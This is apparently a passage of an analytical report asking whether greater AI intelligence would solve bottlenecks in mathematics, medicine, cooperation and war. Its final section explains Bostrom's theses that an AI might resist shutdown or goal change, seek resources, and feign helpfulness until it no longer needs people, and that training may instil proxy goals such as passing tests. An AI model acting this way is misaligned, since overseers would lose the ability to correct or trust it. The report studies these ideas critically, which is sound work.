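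The result also depends on the equal weights. With an elasticity of 0.5, output can never rise by more than a factor of 1/(1 − s), where s is the weight on intelligence. A weight of one half allows at most a doubling, while a weight of 99% allows a hundredfold increase. The model therefore predicts much larger gains in fields where thinking is nearly all of the work. It also suggests spending money on everything else once intelligence is abundant. With I at 1,000 and an elasticity of 0.5, doubling everything else raises output from about 2 to about 4.

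We can't determine the true elasticity from any of this. We don't even know what a thousandfold rise in intelligence would be, since a thousand competent researchers are not equivalent to one mind that understands what none of them could.

### Weak links and harder ideas

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, has long argued that production has weak links. A factory with superb machines and an unreliable power supply produces little, and better machines won't change that. In a 2017 paper with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones, he applied the idea to AI, arguing that even if machines take over most tasks, growth may depend on the essential tasks that remain hard to improve. The calculation of runaway progress that Yudkowsky made as a teenager left out such tasks.

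The history of computers offers some evidence that more intelligence might not speed up economic growth. The first commercial microprocessor, in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, and by 2021 a laptop chip could have 57 billion. Arithmetic, once a skilled job, became practically free, yet American income per person kept growing at roughly 2% a year. But arithmetic is only a small part of intelligence, so growth might still speed up if machines could do all of a scientist's thinking.

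The best economic evidence for the scarcity claim is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. It compares the pace of progress with the number of researchers. Keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Crop yields and medicine showed similar patterns. Across the American economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years, so the country had to double its research effort in that time to keep growth steady.

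The number of human researchers can't keep growing forever. Birth rates are falling in most rich countries, and only so many people want to be, or could be, good scientists. If new ideas require ever more researchers, then researchers are scarce, and AI systems that did research would relieve the shortage. But some of the decline in output per researcher may come from paperwork or poor funding decisions, which more researchers would not fix.

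The same finding also implies a limit on what more researchers would achieve. Bloom and his colleagues model the rate of progress as the number of researchers divided by a power of the level of technology, and they estimate that power at about 3 for the whole economy. On that formula, a permanent thousandfold increase in research effort eventually makes technology about ten times as advanced as it would otherwise be, because ten is the cube root of a thousand. At 2% a year, a tenfold improvement takes about 115 years. Getting a good part of it early would be wonderful, but it is far less than a thousandfold gain, and the calculation makes the generous assumption that all the new researchers have laboratories to work in.

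### Mathematics

Mathematics comes closer than any other field to needing only thought. A mathematician needs no patients or factories, and a computer can often check the result. If extra intelligence would achieve a lot in any field, it should do so in mathematics, and the events of 2026 suggest that it does.

On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth can develop a singularity (a point where the mathematical description fails) in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. An unreleased model took about 88 hours, plus 17 hours for formalisation and verification, according to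 Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

Formalisation means translating a proof into a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every logical step. A team led by Anders Hansen, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge, found that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes proof did not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. In late November mathematicians still thought the proof appeared correct but had not been fully vetted, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. By then Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had announced a stronger result on the same problem.

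OpenAI's next release was much larger and less tidy. The company gave roughly 4,000 problems to an unreleased model, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. A day later it withdrew three because of a sign error, and it also revised 14 others. A company representative said that about half of the results had gone out without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The number of manuscripts is therefore a poor measure of how much mathematics advanced,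 though even a small fraction of them would have been a remarkable year's work for a university department.

The Riemann hypothesis is a stronger case. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros of a certain function (the inputs at which it equals zero), apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line. These zeros govern how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) reports that a research version of its AI model Claude tried to prove the hypothesis and failed. Claude did raise the share of zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

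On 20 November Alpöge announced a proof of the whole hypothesis. He had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, without a conventional paper. The volunteers who maintain Lean and its shared mathematical library checked the code overnight, and the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expresses "full confidence" that the proof is correct. Experts had already vetted the library's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several separately written programs checked the logic. Two of those programs have been formally proved unable to accept a false argument.

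Anthropic researchers then used Claude to shorten the proof, and had cut it to about 76,000 lines by 25 November. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking it the next day and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He is also writing a human-readable account. A draft of 22 November ran to 265 pages and still lacked readable proofs of several steps. The proof is almost certainly right, but nobody can yet explain all of it. The Clay Institute will not consider awarding the prize until a solution has appeared in a suitable publication, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it.

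These results are good evidence that a shortage of intelligence was holding mathematics back. Another Millennium problem, on Yang–Mills theory (the mathematics behind much of particle physics), is an especially clear example. In October OpenAI said that its model had solved half of the problem, and a committee of five physicists later agreed. The proof builds on work that one man, Tadeusz Balaban, did in the 1980s. Edward Witten, a physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in New Jersey, says in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that "if there had been ten Balabans", somebody would have finished the job by the 1990s.

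People might eventually have solved the Riemann hypothesis without AI. Alessandro Masullo, an Italian mathematician, had worked on it for nearly 12 years without using AI, and other mathematicians are still reviewing his 900-page draft, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. If the draft is correct, Claude brought the answer forward by much less than people would have guessed at the start of the year.

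Human attention also became scarcer as proofs became easier to produce. Someone has to work out which of several hundred results are important and what new ideas they contain. Software eased part of this bottleneck by checking 17 million lines, which no person could have done by hand. It helped less with understanding the results, which mathematicians often value more than knowing that a statement is true.

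The effects outside mathematics have been small so far. The Riemann hypothesis has no immediate practical applications, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, and Witten doubts that the Yang–Mills proof will change how physicists work. It is too early to expect much, and pure mathematics has often turned out to be useful decades later. But a field can have a very high return to intelligence and still do little to solve the problems that the scarcity claim is about.

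### Software

Software is closer to ordinary economic life, and AI systems write much of it. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI tools raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases of finished software by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. Programmers still have to decide what to build, review the code, test it with the rest of the software and persuade people to use it.

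If we treat these figures as describing the same developers, coding activity rose to 2.8 times its old level and releases to 1.3 times theirs. The two-input model can reproduce both changes with an elasticity of either 0.5 or 1. At 0.5, coding has a weight of about 36%, and no amount of extra coding could raise releases more than 56% above their old level. At 1, coding has a weight of about 25%, and a thousandfold increase in coding would multiply releases nearly sixfold. The study's headline figures aren't enough to determine which elasticity is right.

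Download counts may also understate the benefit if people increasingly make programs for their own use. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter mentions a user, Eli Tyre, who spent about 70 hours of screen time over two months building software that an AI model estimated would previously have taken at least 7,000 hours. A model's estimate of the time saved is weak evidence, and nobody knows how much of that software a company would have paid for.

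### Medicine

In medicine, thinking is a much smaller part of the work. Moderna and its partners at the US National Institutes of Health designed their Covid-19 vaccine within about two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. American regulators authorised it in December. Nearly all of the eleven months went on testing and manufacturing, so a superintelligence that designed the same vaccine instantly would have saved about two days.

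Ordinary drugs take far longer. An industry analysis of 2011 to 2020 found that a successful drug took about ten and a half years to go from its first human trial to approval, and that only about 8% of drugs that entered trials were approved. If AI shortened the laboratory work before the trials from five years to one and a half, the total time would fall from fifteen and a half years to twelve, a reduction of less than a quarter.

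Rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs, was designed quickly with AI but still needs years of human trials. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's biological target and design the molecule, and says it had a candidate ready for preclinical work in about 18 months. Human trials were under way by early 2022. In 2025 the company and its collaborators published a 12-week trial with 71 patients, in which those on the highest dose gained some lung capacity on average while those on placebo lost a little. The result is encouraging, but the trial was far too small to establish that the drug works. By the end of 2025, no regulator had approved a drug that AI had designed from the start.

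AI could help more by picking better drugs than by speeding up trials. If it raised the share of drugs that succeed from 8% to 16%, the same number of trials would produce twice as many treatments, though none would arrive sooner. In an early count of AI-discovered molecules in trials, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) found that 21 of 24 had passed the first phase, which mainly tests safety. That is clearly better than the usual rate. In the second phase, which begins to test whether a drug works, only four of ten succeeded, about the same as for other drugs. With only ten drugs, the true rate could be much higher or lower, but these results don't show that AI has become better at predicting which drugs will cure people.

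A much more effective drug would also be easier to test. Amodei points out that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work. The number of patients needed to detect a benefit falls with the square of its size, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many. The main trial of lecanemab, an Alzheimer's drug with a modest benefit, had 1,795 patients. A drug three times as good could have shown its benefit with about 200, although finding rare side effects would still take many more. By designing better drugs, greater intelligence would therefore reduce the number of trial patients needed. But for children who die because known treatments never reach them, a better drug helps only if it is also easier to deliver.

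### Whether a superintelligence would find ways around

*Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, concluded from the Riemann proof that a lack of intelligence no longer keeps AI from far outdoing people in all fields. He wrote that AI still needs "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation." By plumbing he presumably means the dull work of connecting a model to the tools and records it needs. He argued that since December 2024 models had been able to solve competition problems far harder than anything most engineers face in a working day, but that it still took two years of work on the other gaps to make them good at coding and other practical tasks.

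Wang expects AI to become the greatest contributor to progress in nearly every field. But his view that AI no longer lacks intelligence fits awkwardly with premise 2. If he is right, building a more intelligent model is not obviously the best next step. Better laboratory robots or hospital records might do more good.

He may also be using "intelligence" too narrowly. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the skill behind the Riemann proof doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, in which case a model could solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. This report uses the word more broadly, so a system that can't pick up the know-how for a new job as quickly as a capable person is short of intelligence, however good it is at mathematics.

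Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, also think that the main obstacles lie outside the models, but they expect slow progress in overcoming them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish progress in AI methods from building useful products and from people adopting those products. They compare AI mainly to electricity. Factory owners at first replaced the central steam engine with an electric motor and left everything else where it was, which gained them little. The large benefits came decades later, after owners rebuilt factories around many small motors and reorganised the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread similarly over decades, especially in fields such as medicine, where mistakes are dangerous.

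The results in mathematics don't refute them, because their argument is mainly about fields in which organisations have to change. The software study fits that argument quite well. Unlike electricity, though, a superintelligence could plan the factory's reorganisation, write the training manuals and design the robots. It could also start new firms instead of waiting for old ones to adapt. In the model's terms, intelligence might produce more of "everything else", or raise the elasticity by finding substitutes for it. Amodei expects something like this, but only over time.

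Working out the shape of a single protein in a laboratory could take years. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts these shapes from the proteins' chemical sequences, and its developers have published predictions for about 200 million proteins. Many biologists can now skip an experiment that they would once have needed. But AlphaFold was trained on roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined over half a century, and for many questions in medicine no such collection exists.

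Alzheimer's disease shows how approving a drug on the basis of an early sign can fail when the sign hasn't been shown to be reliable. In 2021 American regulators approved aducanumab without clear proof that it helped patients, largely because it cleared amyloid from the brain, which they considered reasonably likely to help. The two main trials had given conflicting results, doubts about the drug persisted, and Biogen gave it up in 2024. A superintelligence might find a much better early sign of whether a dementia drug works, but someone would still have to check it against what happened to patients over several years, unless existing records already showed that it was reliable.

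A superintelligence would therefore find ways around some bottlenecks, probably more than today's experts can name. It is least likely to succeed where progress depends on an observation that nobody has made. It might get past a cautious regulator or a reluctant patient more easily than it could make a mouse age faster, though Amodei assumes that a well-designed system would refuse to do so by illegitimate means. Some of these human constraints are only bad paperwork, but others protect a patient's right to refuse an experiment.

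## Whether smarter agents cooperate better

In wars, arms races and overfishing, the parties may all want different things, and each may be thinking clearly. Economists would call these coordination problems, where each party acts sensibly for itself and all end up worse off than they could be. Aaronson's prison, which the inmates could escape only by acting together, is an example. These are the hardest cases for the scarcity claim, since clever people can get stuck in them too.

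### One round and many rounds

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. The table gives the points one player earns, and the game is the same for the other.

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects earns 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two players who care only about their own points therefore both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each. Better reasoning doesn't help them. Two players who don't follow the argument might even cooperate by mistake and earn more than two who follow it.

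The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed an exception in the 1980s. If both players know that they think in exactly the same way, they will make the same choice, so each should compare the payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation with the 1 for mutual defection, and cooperate. Most game theorists reject this, because one player's choice does not cause the other's. The situation rarely arises between people, though two copies of one AI model come close to it. Even then, the players would cooperate because they think alike rather than because they are intelligent, so two equally unintelligent copies could also cooperate.

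Foresight starts to matter when the game repeats. Let δ be the weight of the future, for example the chance that there will be another round. Suppose both players cooperate until the other defects, and then defect for ever. If nobody defects, each expects 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects at once gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating pays at least as well when

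3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

With δ at 0.75, cooperation is worth 12 and defection 8. A player who looks only at the current round will defect for the immediate payoff of 5 and end up with 4 less overall.

When players give the future a weight above 0.5, cooperation can last but isn't guaranteed. Two players who each expect the other to defect will keep defecting forever, because neither gains by changing alone. If both know which round is the last, a good reasoner sees no point in cooperating in that round, so none in the round before, and so on back to the first. An intelligent player may also give the future little weight, as a minister might if she expects to lose office in the spring.

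### Students sorted by a reasoning test

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, tested whether intelligence helps people in the repeated game. Students at the University of Warwick first took Raven's test, which asks people to complete abstract patterns. Two days later they came back to play, with high and low scorers in separate sessions. The researchers did not tell them how they had been grouped. The students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in anonymous pairs, changing partners after each game, usually for 45 minutes in all. Mutual cooperation paid each player 48, and mutual defection paid each 25. If only one player defected, the defector got 50 and the cooperator got 12. After each round the game had a 75% chance of continuing.

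In the first five games the two groups cooperated about equally often. The high scorers' rate then rose to between 80% and 90%, while the low scorers' stayed at about 40%. Much of the gap came from low scorers who defected right after both players had cooperated, which gained them two points but ended a profitable partnership. Proto and colleagues liken this to "goal neglect", in which someone knows a rule and can state it but fails to apply it. The high scorers were no more lenient, since they answered defection with defection at least as often, and they did not report stronger moral reasons for cooperating.

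Low scorers did better when they played with high scorers. Cooperation was about 14% lower in sessions with only low scorers than in mixed sessions, while sessions with only high scorers did not differ significantly from mixed ones. The high scorers seem to have taught the others without doing worse themselves.

But when the researchers cut the chance of another round to 50%, cooperation was mostly low in both groups. The formula gives a threshold of (50 − 48)/(50 − 25), or only 8%, for these payoffs, so cooperation could have held in theory, but most of the high scorers failed to establish it.

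These experiments are good evidence that intelligence helps people keep up an arrangement that already benefits them. But the setting favoured cooperation. The temptation to defect was two points on top of 48, the players were equally strong, none could eliminate another, and they didn't know each other's intelligence scores. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found that revealing the players' intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because the more intelligent players trusted less intelligent partners less. People and a superintelligence would presumably know which of them was more intelligent, so this result may be closer to their situation.

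### Language models that share a lake

Researchers have run similar experiments on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a simulation called GovSim, in which five copies of a model fish the same lake. The lake holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately decide how much to catch, then see what everyone took and discuss it, and the remaining fish double. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the stock recovers fully every time and each catches 120 tons over a year. If each takes 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty and they catch nothing more. Two other versions, with a pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic.

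Most of the 15 models ruined the resource every time. The best, GPT-4o, kept it going for the full 12 months in 53% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 47% and GPT-4-turbo with 40%. Models that were better at working out how much the group could safely take also kept the resource going longer. This favours the scarcity claim, as the weaker models seem to have failed partly because they didn't foresee how their catch would affect the resource. But the correlation doesn't show that foresight made the difference, because stronger models tend to be better at other things too.

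Piatti and colleagues also found that overuse rose by 22% when they removed the monthly discussion for the four best models. In a group of GPT-4o agents, one newcomer told to care only about its own profit cut the survival rate from 53% to 33%.

The resource lasted four months longer on average when the researchers gave each agent one extra sentence, which warned that the stock would shrink next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. The researchers interpret this sentence as a prompt to ask "What if everybody does that?", a question that people also use in moral judgement. But it also gave the agents the safe amount, which many of them could not calculate reliably, so having that number may have helped as much as the moral reasoning.

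### Models that reason more and give less

Other experiments suggest the opposite. They compare ordinary language models with "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each agent gets 20 tokens a round and decides how many to put into a common pool, which the experimenters multiply by 1.6 and share out equally. When all seven are in one group, an agent gets back only about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributes, so it loses by contributing even though the group gains. In each round the agents also choose between a group whose members can pay to reward or punish one another and a group without that option.

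Llama-3.3-70B, an ordinary model, gave an average of 18.7 tokens a round, about the same as the 18.3 that people gave in an earlier experiment of the same design. The other ordinary models gave around 14. The reasoning model o1-mini gave 5.4 and wrote that giving nothing would maximise its payoff. The title *Corrupted by Reasoning* is too sweeping, because the reasoning model o3-mini gave more when the researchers let it reason for longer, rising from 9.3 tokens at the lowest setting to 11.1 and then 12.6 at the highest. The last figure comes from a single run, in which the agents earned 37 tokens a round. They would have had 40 if nobody had contributed or punished anyone, so the punishments probably cancelled out the gains from giving.

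*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from four companies. The table shows how many times out of 100 trials each model cooperated in single-round games.

| Models (without reasoning / with reasoning) | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o / o1 | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
| Google Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
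| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |

The drop in cooperation is very large for OpenAI's and Google's models and small for Claude, so reasoning does not by itself make a model selfish. The games also lasted only one round, so defecting was the best choice for a player who wanted only points. The reasoning models may have been better at scoring points, a task that the ordinary models, which tend to sound helpful, had not really attempted.

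Li and Shirado then had groups of four play ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, while all-o1 groups earned only 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on their contributions, but the more o1 agents a group had, the less it earned overall. This looks like the prisoner's dilemma, except that the researchers did not tell the models the game was repeated, so the models could hardly plan for later rounds. The researchers said only that future interactions were uncertain, to keep the models from reproducing textbook advice for repeated games.

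How much the framing matters varies. One sentence changed the outcome in GovSim. When GPT-4o first broke its decision into steps in another test, cooperation fell from 96% to 33% with 15 steps, and in one example the model itself had written "ensure self-interest" into the steps. But Piedrahita and colleagues changed the rules and rewrote the prompt as a story for two of their models, and the pattern stayed largely the same. The results probably depend a good deal on what a model takes its goal to be, and reasoning makes it pursue that goal more consistently. Whether more intelligence would also give it better goals is a separate question.

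All these models date from early 2025 or before and are far weaker than the ones that produced the mathematical proofs of 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. Later work has paid more attention to institutions. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) is about self-government in a GovSim commons and cites experiments from the same year with elected leaders and with reputations. Human fishing villages found similar remedies long ago. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented communities that had kept shared waters and pastures productive for generations through local rules, mutual monitoring and modest fines, without anyone of unusual intelligence in charge.

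### Why well-informed states still go to war

War destroys things that both sides would like to keep, so two governments that could foresee the result should prefer to agree to it without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asks what stops them. In his example, two states dispute $100. Either can start a war, which would cost each side $20 and which each has a 50% chance of winning. War is then worth $30 to each side, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, let p be state A's chance of winning, and let c_A and c_B be the two sides' costs as shares of the prize. If neither side likes gambling, both prefer any deal that gives A more than p − c_A and less than p + c_B.

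States can miss such a deal because they have poor information. If each state is sure it would win, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. They could share what they know, but each gains by exaggerating its strength, so neither has much reason to believe the other. In 1904 Russia's leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty, and Japan had a much better intelligence service. Japan could not correct Russia's mistake by talking, because the Russians would have dismissed its claims as a bluff, and proving them would have revealed its plan of attack.

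Greater intelligence might prevent some wars by helping governments judge their relative strength. Fearon notes that analysts with the same facts can reach different forecasts because war is complicated, and he suspects that this may cause more disagreement about relative strength than secrets do. He knew of no clear case in which a government took an opponent's firmness in a crisis as a sign that its own army was less likely to win. A very good forecaster working for both sides could correct such errors. Of the causes of war, this one best fits the claim that the world's main problems come from too little intelligence.

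The other reason is that states cannot always commit to a deal, even when they agree on all the facts. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers with no sheriff. Both would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated interaction doesn't deter this, because the victim cannot retaliate later. Suppose that in the $100 dispute whoever strikes first wins 80% of the time. A surprise attack is then worth $60 to either side, and no split of $100 can give both that much. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been so large. He thinks they more often narrow the range of deals both sides would accept and make other problems harder to solve, as they did in July 1914.

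A shift in power has a similar effect. Suppose a rising state has a 50% chance of winning a war this year and 70% in every later year, and that by fighting, its declining rival would lose the equivalent of one year's full possession of everything in dispute, even if it won. The rising state can offer at most to concede everything this year, because it cannot bind itself to later concessions. Once it is stronger, it will leave the rival only just enough to make war not worth fighting. If the rival values each year at 90% of the year before, war now is worth 4 years of full possession to it and peace 2.8, so it attacks. If it values each year at only half the year before, war is worth 0 and peace 1, so it accepts its decline. The weight on the future that supports cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma therefore leads to war here.

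German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russia's army in roughly this way, and Russia could not credibly promise restraint ten years ahead. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. Better analysts would not have removed either fear, and both may well have been correct. Fearon also leaves out leaders who gain from a war while their soldiers and citizens suffer, though he thinks such cases are very important. Jacobs's reply to Andreessen was that a clever adviser to such a leader may only make the war more effective.

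### AI as negotiator, inspector and sheriff

AI could still help people who want an agreement. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues reported on an AI system that drafted statements of common ground for small groups in Britain who disagreed about politics. Participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators slightly more often than not. Diplomats negotiate over many more issues at once, and an AI system might find trades among those issues that people would overlook.

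But the British participants had little to gain from bluffing. In Fearon's basic model, one state makes a single demand and the other accepts or fights. Letting the second state speak before the demand changes neither the demand nor the risk of war, because it would always claim to be ready to fight and the claim would carry no information. An eloquent machine would face the same difficulty as an eloquent ambassador. It would do more good if both sides let it examine their secrets and report only the likely outcome of a war. That might have spared Japan from having to reveal its plan. Each side would still have to trust that the other had not tampered with the machine or shown it false records.

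Verification is more promising, because science has improved it before. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space, but not underground, partly because they could not agree on inspections. Seismologists have since become very good at telling explosions from earthquakes, and the monitoring network set up for the 1996 test-ban treaty detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. These advances removed much of the original obstacle, but the 1996 treaty is still not in force, because several states that must ratify it have not done so. AI could similarly search satellite images and shipping records for signs of cheating, but it could also help states hide their cheating, and nobody can yet tell whether it would help inspectors or cheats more.

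Enforcement is harder. In theory, two states could address the gunslingers' problem directly by giving the sheriff's job to an AI system that neither can switch off. But a system able to punish a great power could probably also rule it, so both states would have to be very sure of the system's goals before they agreed.

Each government is more likely to start with its own AI adviser. If both advisers are honest and forecast well, their estimates should move closer together and leave more room for a deal. But the advisers might also find better bluffs and surprise attacks, and each government would have to guess about the other's AI as well.

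The race to build superintelligence could start a war before anyone finishes building a machine that might eventually help keep the peace. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's account to a world in which one state is about to develop superintelligence, and argues that the risk of a pre-emptive attack is significant, mainly because of commitment problems. A rival that expects to be at the leader's mercy in two years has a reason to strike now, even if it believes the leader means well today. In Fearon's model, a rising state can avoid attack by giving away part of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did when they let their rivals take compensating territory. A country that led in AI could likewise share its systems with its rivals, but this would also give them the systems' military capabilities.

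## Whether greater intelligence brings better aims

A superintelligence would inspect arsenals or cure dementia only if it used its ability for those purposes. Premise 3 of the argument assumes it would, but the machine's own goals might have little to do with human welfare. Yudkowsky's change of mind about AI was largely about whether aims improve as intelligence grows.

### Bostrom's two theses

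Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that greater intelligence need not bring better aims. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake.

Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A planner compares possible actions by how well they serve a goal, and this method works the same way for any goal. Changing one sign in a chess program that searches for the best move makes it search just as effectively for the worst. So a highly intelligent agent could have nearly any goal. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent machine that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

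One objection is that intelligence brings knowledge, perhaps including moral knowledge, which might change what the agent wants. The objection fails if the philosopher David Hume was right that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. But Bostrom doesn't rely on Hume. He argues that even if some moral beliefs do motivate, an agent might have stronger desires that override them, or might become extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. It might also be so alien that it has nothing like human beliefs and desires.

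Bostrom uses an example from the moral philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way except when it falls on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit calls this irrational, and Bostrom leaves that open. Even if it is irrational, the man could still be excellent at planning for what he wants, for example by scheduling all his operations for Tuesdays.

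Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means. A machine whose only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it will calculate more digits if it keeps running. It would also have a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, since a later version with a different goal would calculate fewer. And it would have a reason to seek greater intelligence, better technology and more computers, which would all help it calculate more.

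Pinker accepts part of this. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, his 2022 exchange with Aaronson, he says that a goal is neither intelligent nor unintelligent and that somebody has to build it in. But he doubts that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". The machine calculating pi would take over the power station without any such lust, because it would need the electricity.

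A modest goal doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Bostrom points out that a machine told to make 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources to keep checking that it had made 32. But the thesis describes a tendency, which by his account holds only if the goal extends into the future and extra resources are worth what it takes to get them. He says powerful rivals complicate matters in ways nobody fully understands. An agent might change its own goals so that others could trust its promises, which is what Fearon's gunslingers would need to do.

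Together, the two theses imply that good behaviour is weak evidence of good aims. A machine that needed people's help to calculate pi would have a reason to be helpful, but only until it expected to calculate more digits without them.

### From possible to likely

It is hard to deny that such minds are possible, but that is little evidence of what developers will build, as Bostrom notes in a footnote to his paper. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes a "switcheroo" in which people defend the claim that such minds are possible and then treat hostile AI as likely.

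The complaint is partly fair. Bostrom adds that a machine that cares only about pi is "probably technically easier" to build than one that values human welfare. This was a reasonable guess in 2012, because a programmer could specify pi in a few lines but nobody could specify human welfare. Developers now train most of their systems on enormous amounts of human writing, which gives the systems most of their general ability, and then reward the answers that people prefer. That process seems unlikely to produce a mind that cares only about pi.

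However, premise 3 can fail in less extreme ways. Training might give a system a goal that is close to the intended one but wrong, such as winning people's approval instead of improving their welfare, or passing a program's tests instead of making the program work. If extra intelligence doesn't correct the goal, it makes the system better at pursuing it, and the system still has instrumental reasons to gather resources and resist correction. The stronger version of the orthogonality thesis is best read as a claim about these cases, so whether it holds depends on whether intelligence itself tends to improve goals.

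### The case that reason improves aims

Socrates thought that nobody does wrong willingly. In Plato's *Protagoras*, he explains apparent cases as errors of measurement. An immediate pleasure looks larger than it is, as a nearby house looks larger than a distant one, and somebody who could measure pleasures and pains correctly would not make this mistake. This account fits gamblers, quite a few governments, and the students in Proto's experiment who gave up a profitable partnership for two points.

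But Socrates is describing someone who already wants what is good for himself. In the *Gorgias*, he argues that such a person should treat others well because doing wrong damages the wrongdoer's own soul, which is worse than suffering the wrong. That argument doesn't apply to a machine that has no well-being of its own, or doesn't care about it.

Moral realists, who think that some acts are right or wrong whatever anyone believes, have a more promising argument. Peter Singer compares reasoning to an escalator that may carry people further than they meant to go. If someone defends his own interests with reasons his neighbours could accept, those reasons also apply to strangers, and perhaps to animals. Parfit argued that the best versions of three rival moral theories agree. If careful reasoners converge because there is a truth to find, a superintelligence should find it sooner. It might also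 notice wrongs that nearly everyone now overlooks, as most people once failed to see that slavery was wrong.

Philosophers haven't converged much on ethics. In a large 2020 survey of the profession, about 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, but support was spread fairly evenly across the three main families of moral theory. Convergence may require more intelligence than philosophers have. But Bostrom argues that even if anyone who fully understood the moral facts were bound to act on them, an agent could be a formidable planner without that kind of understanding. A realist may refuse to call such an agent truly intelligent, but it could still harm people. Even an agent that did act on the moral facts might not be safe for humans, because those facts might not favour them.

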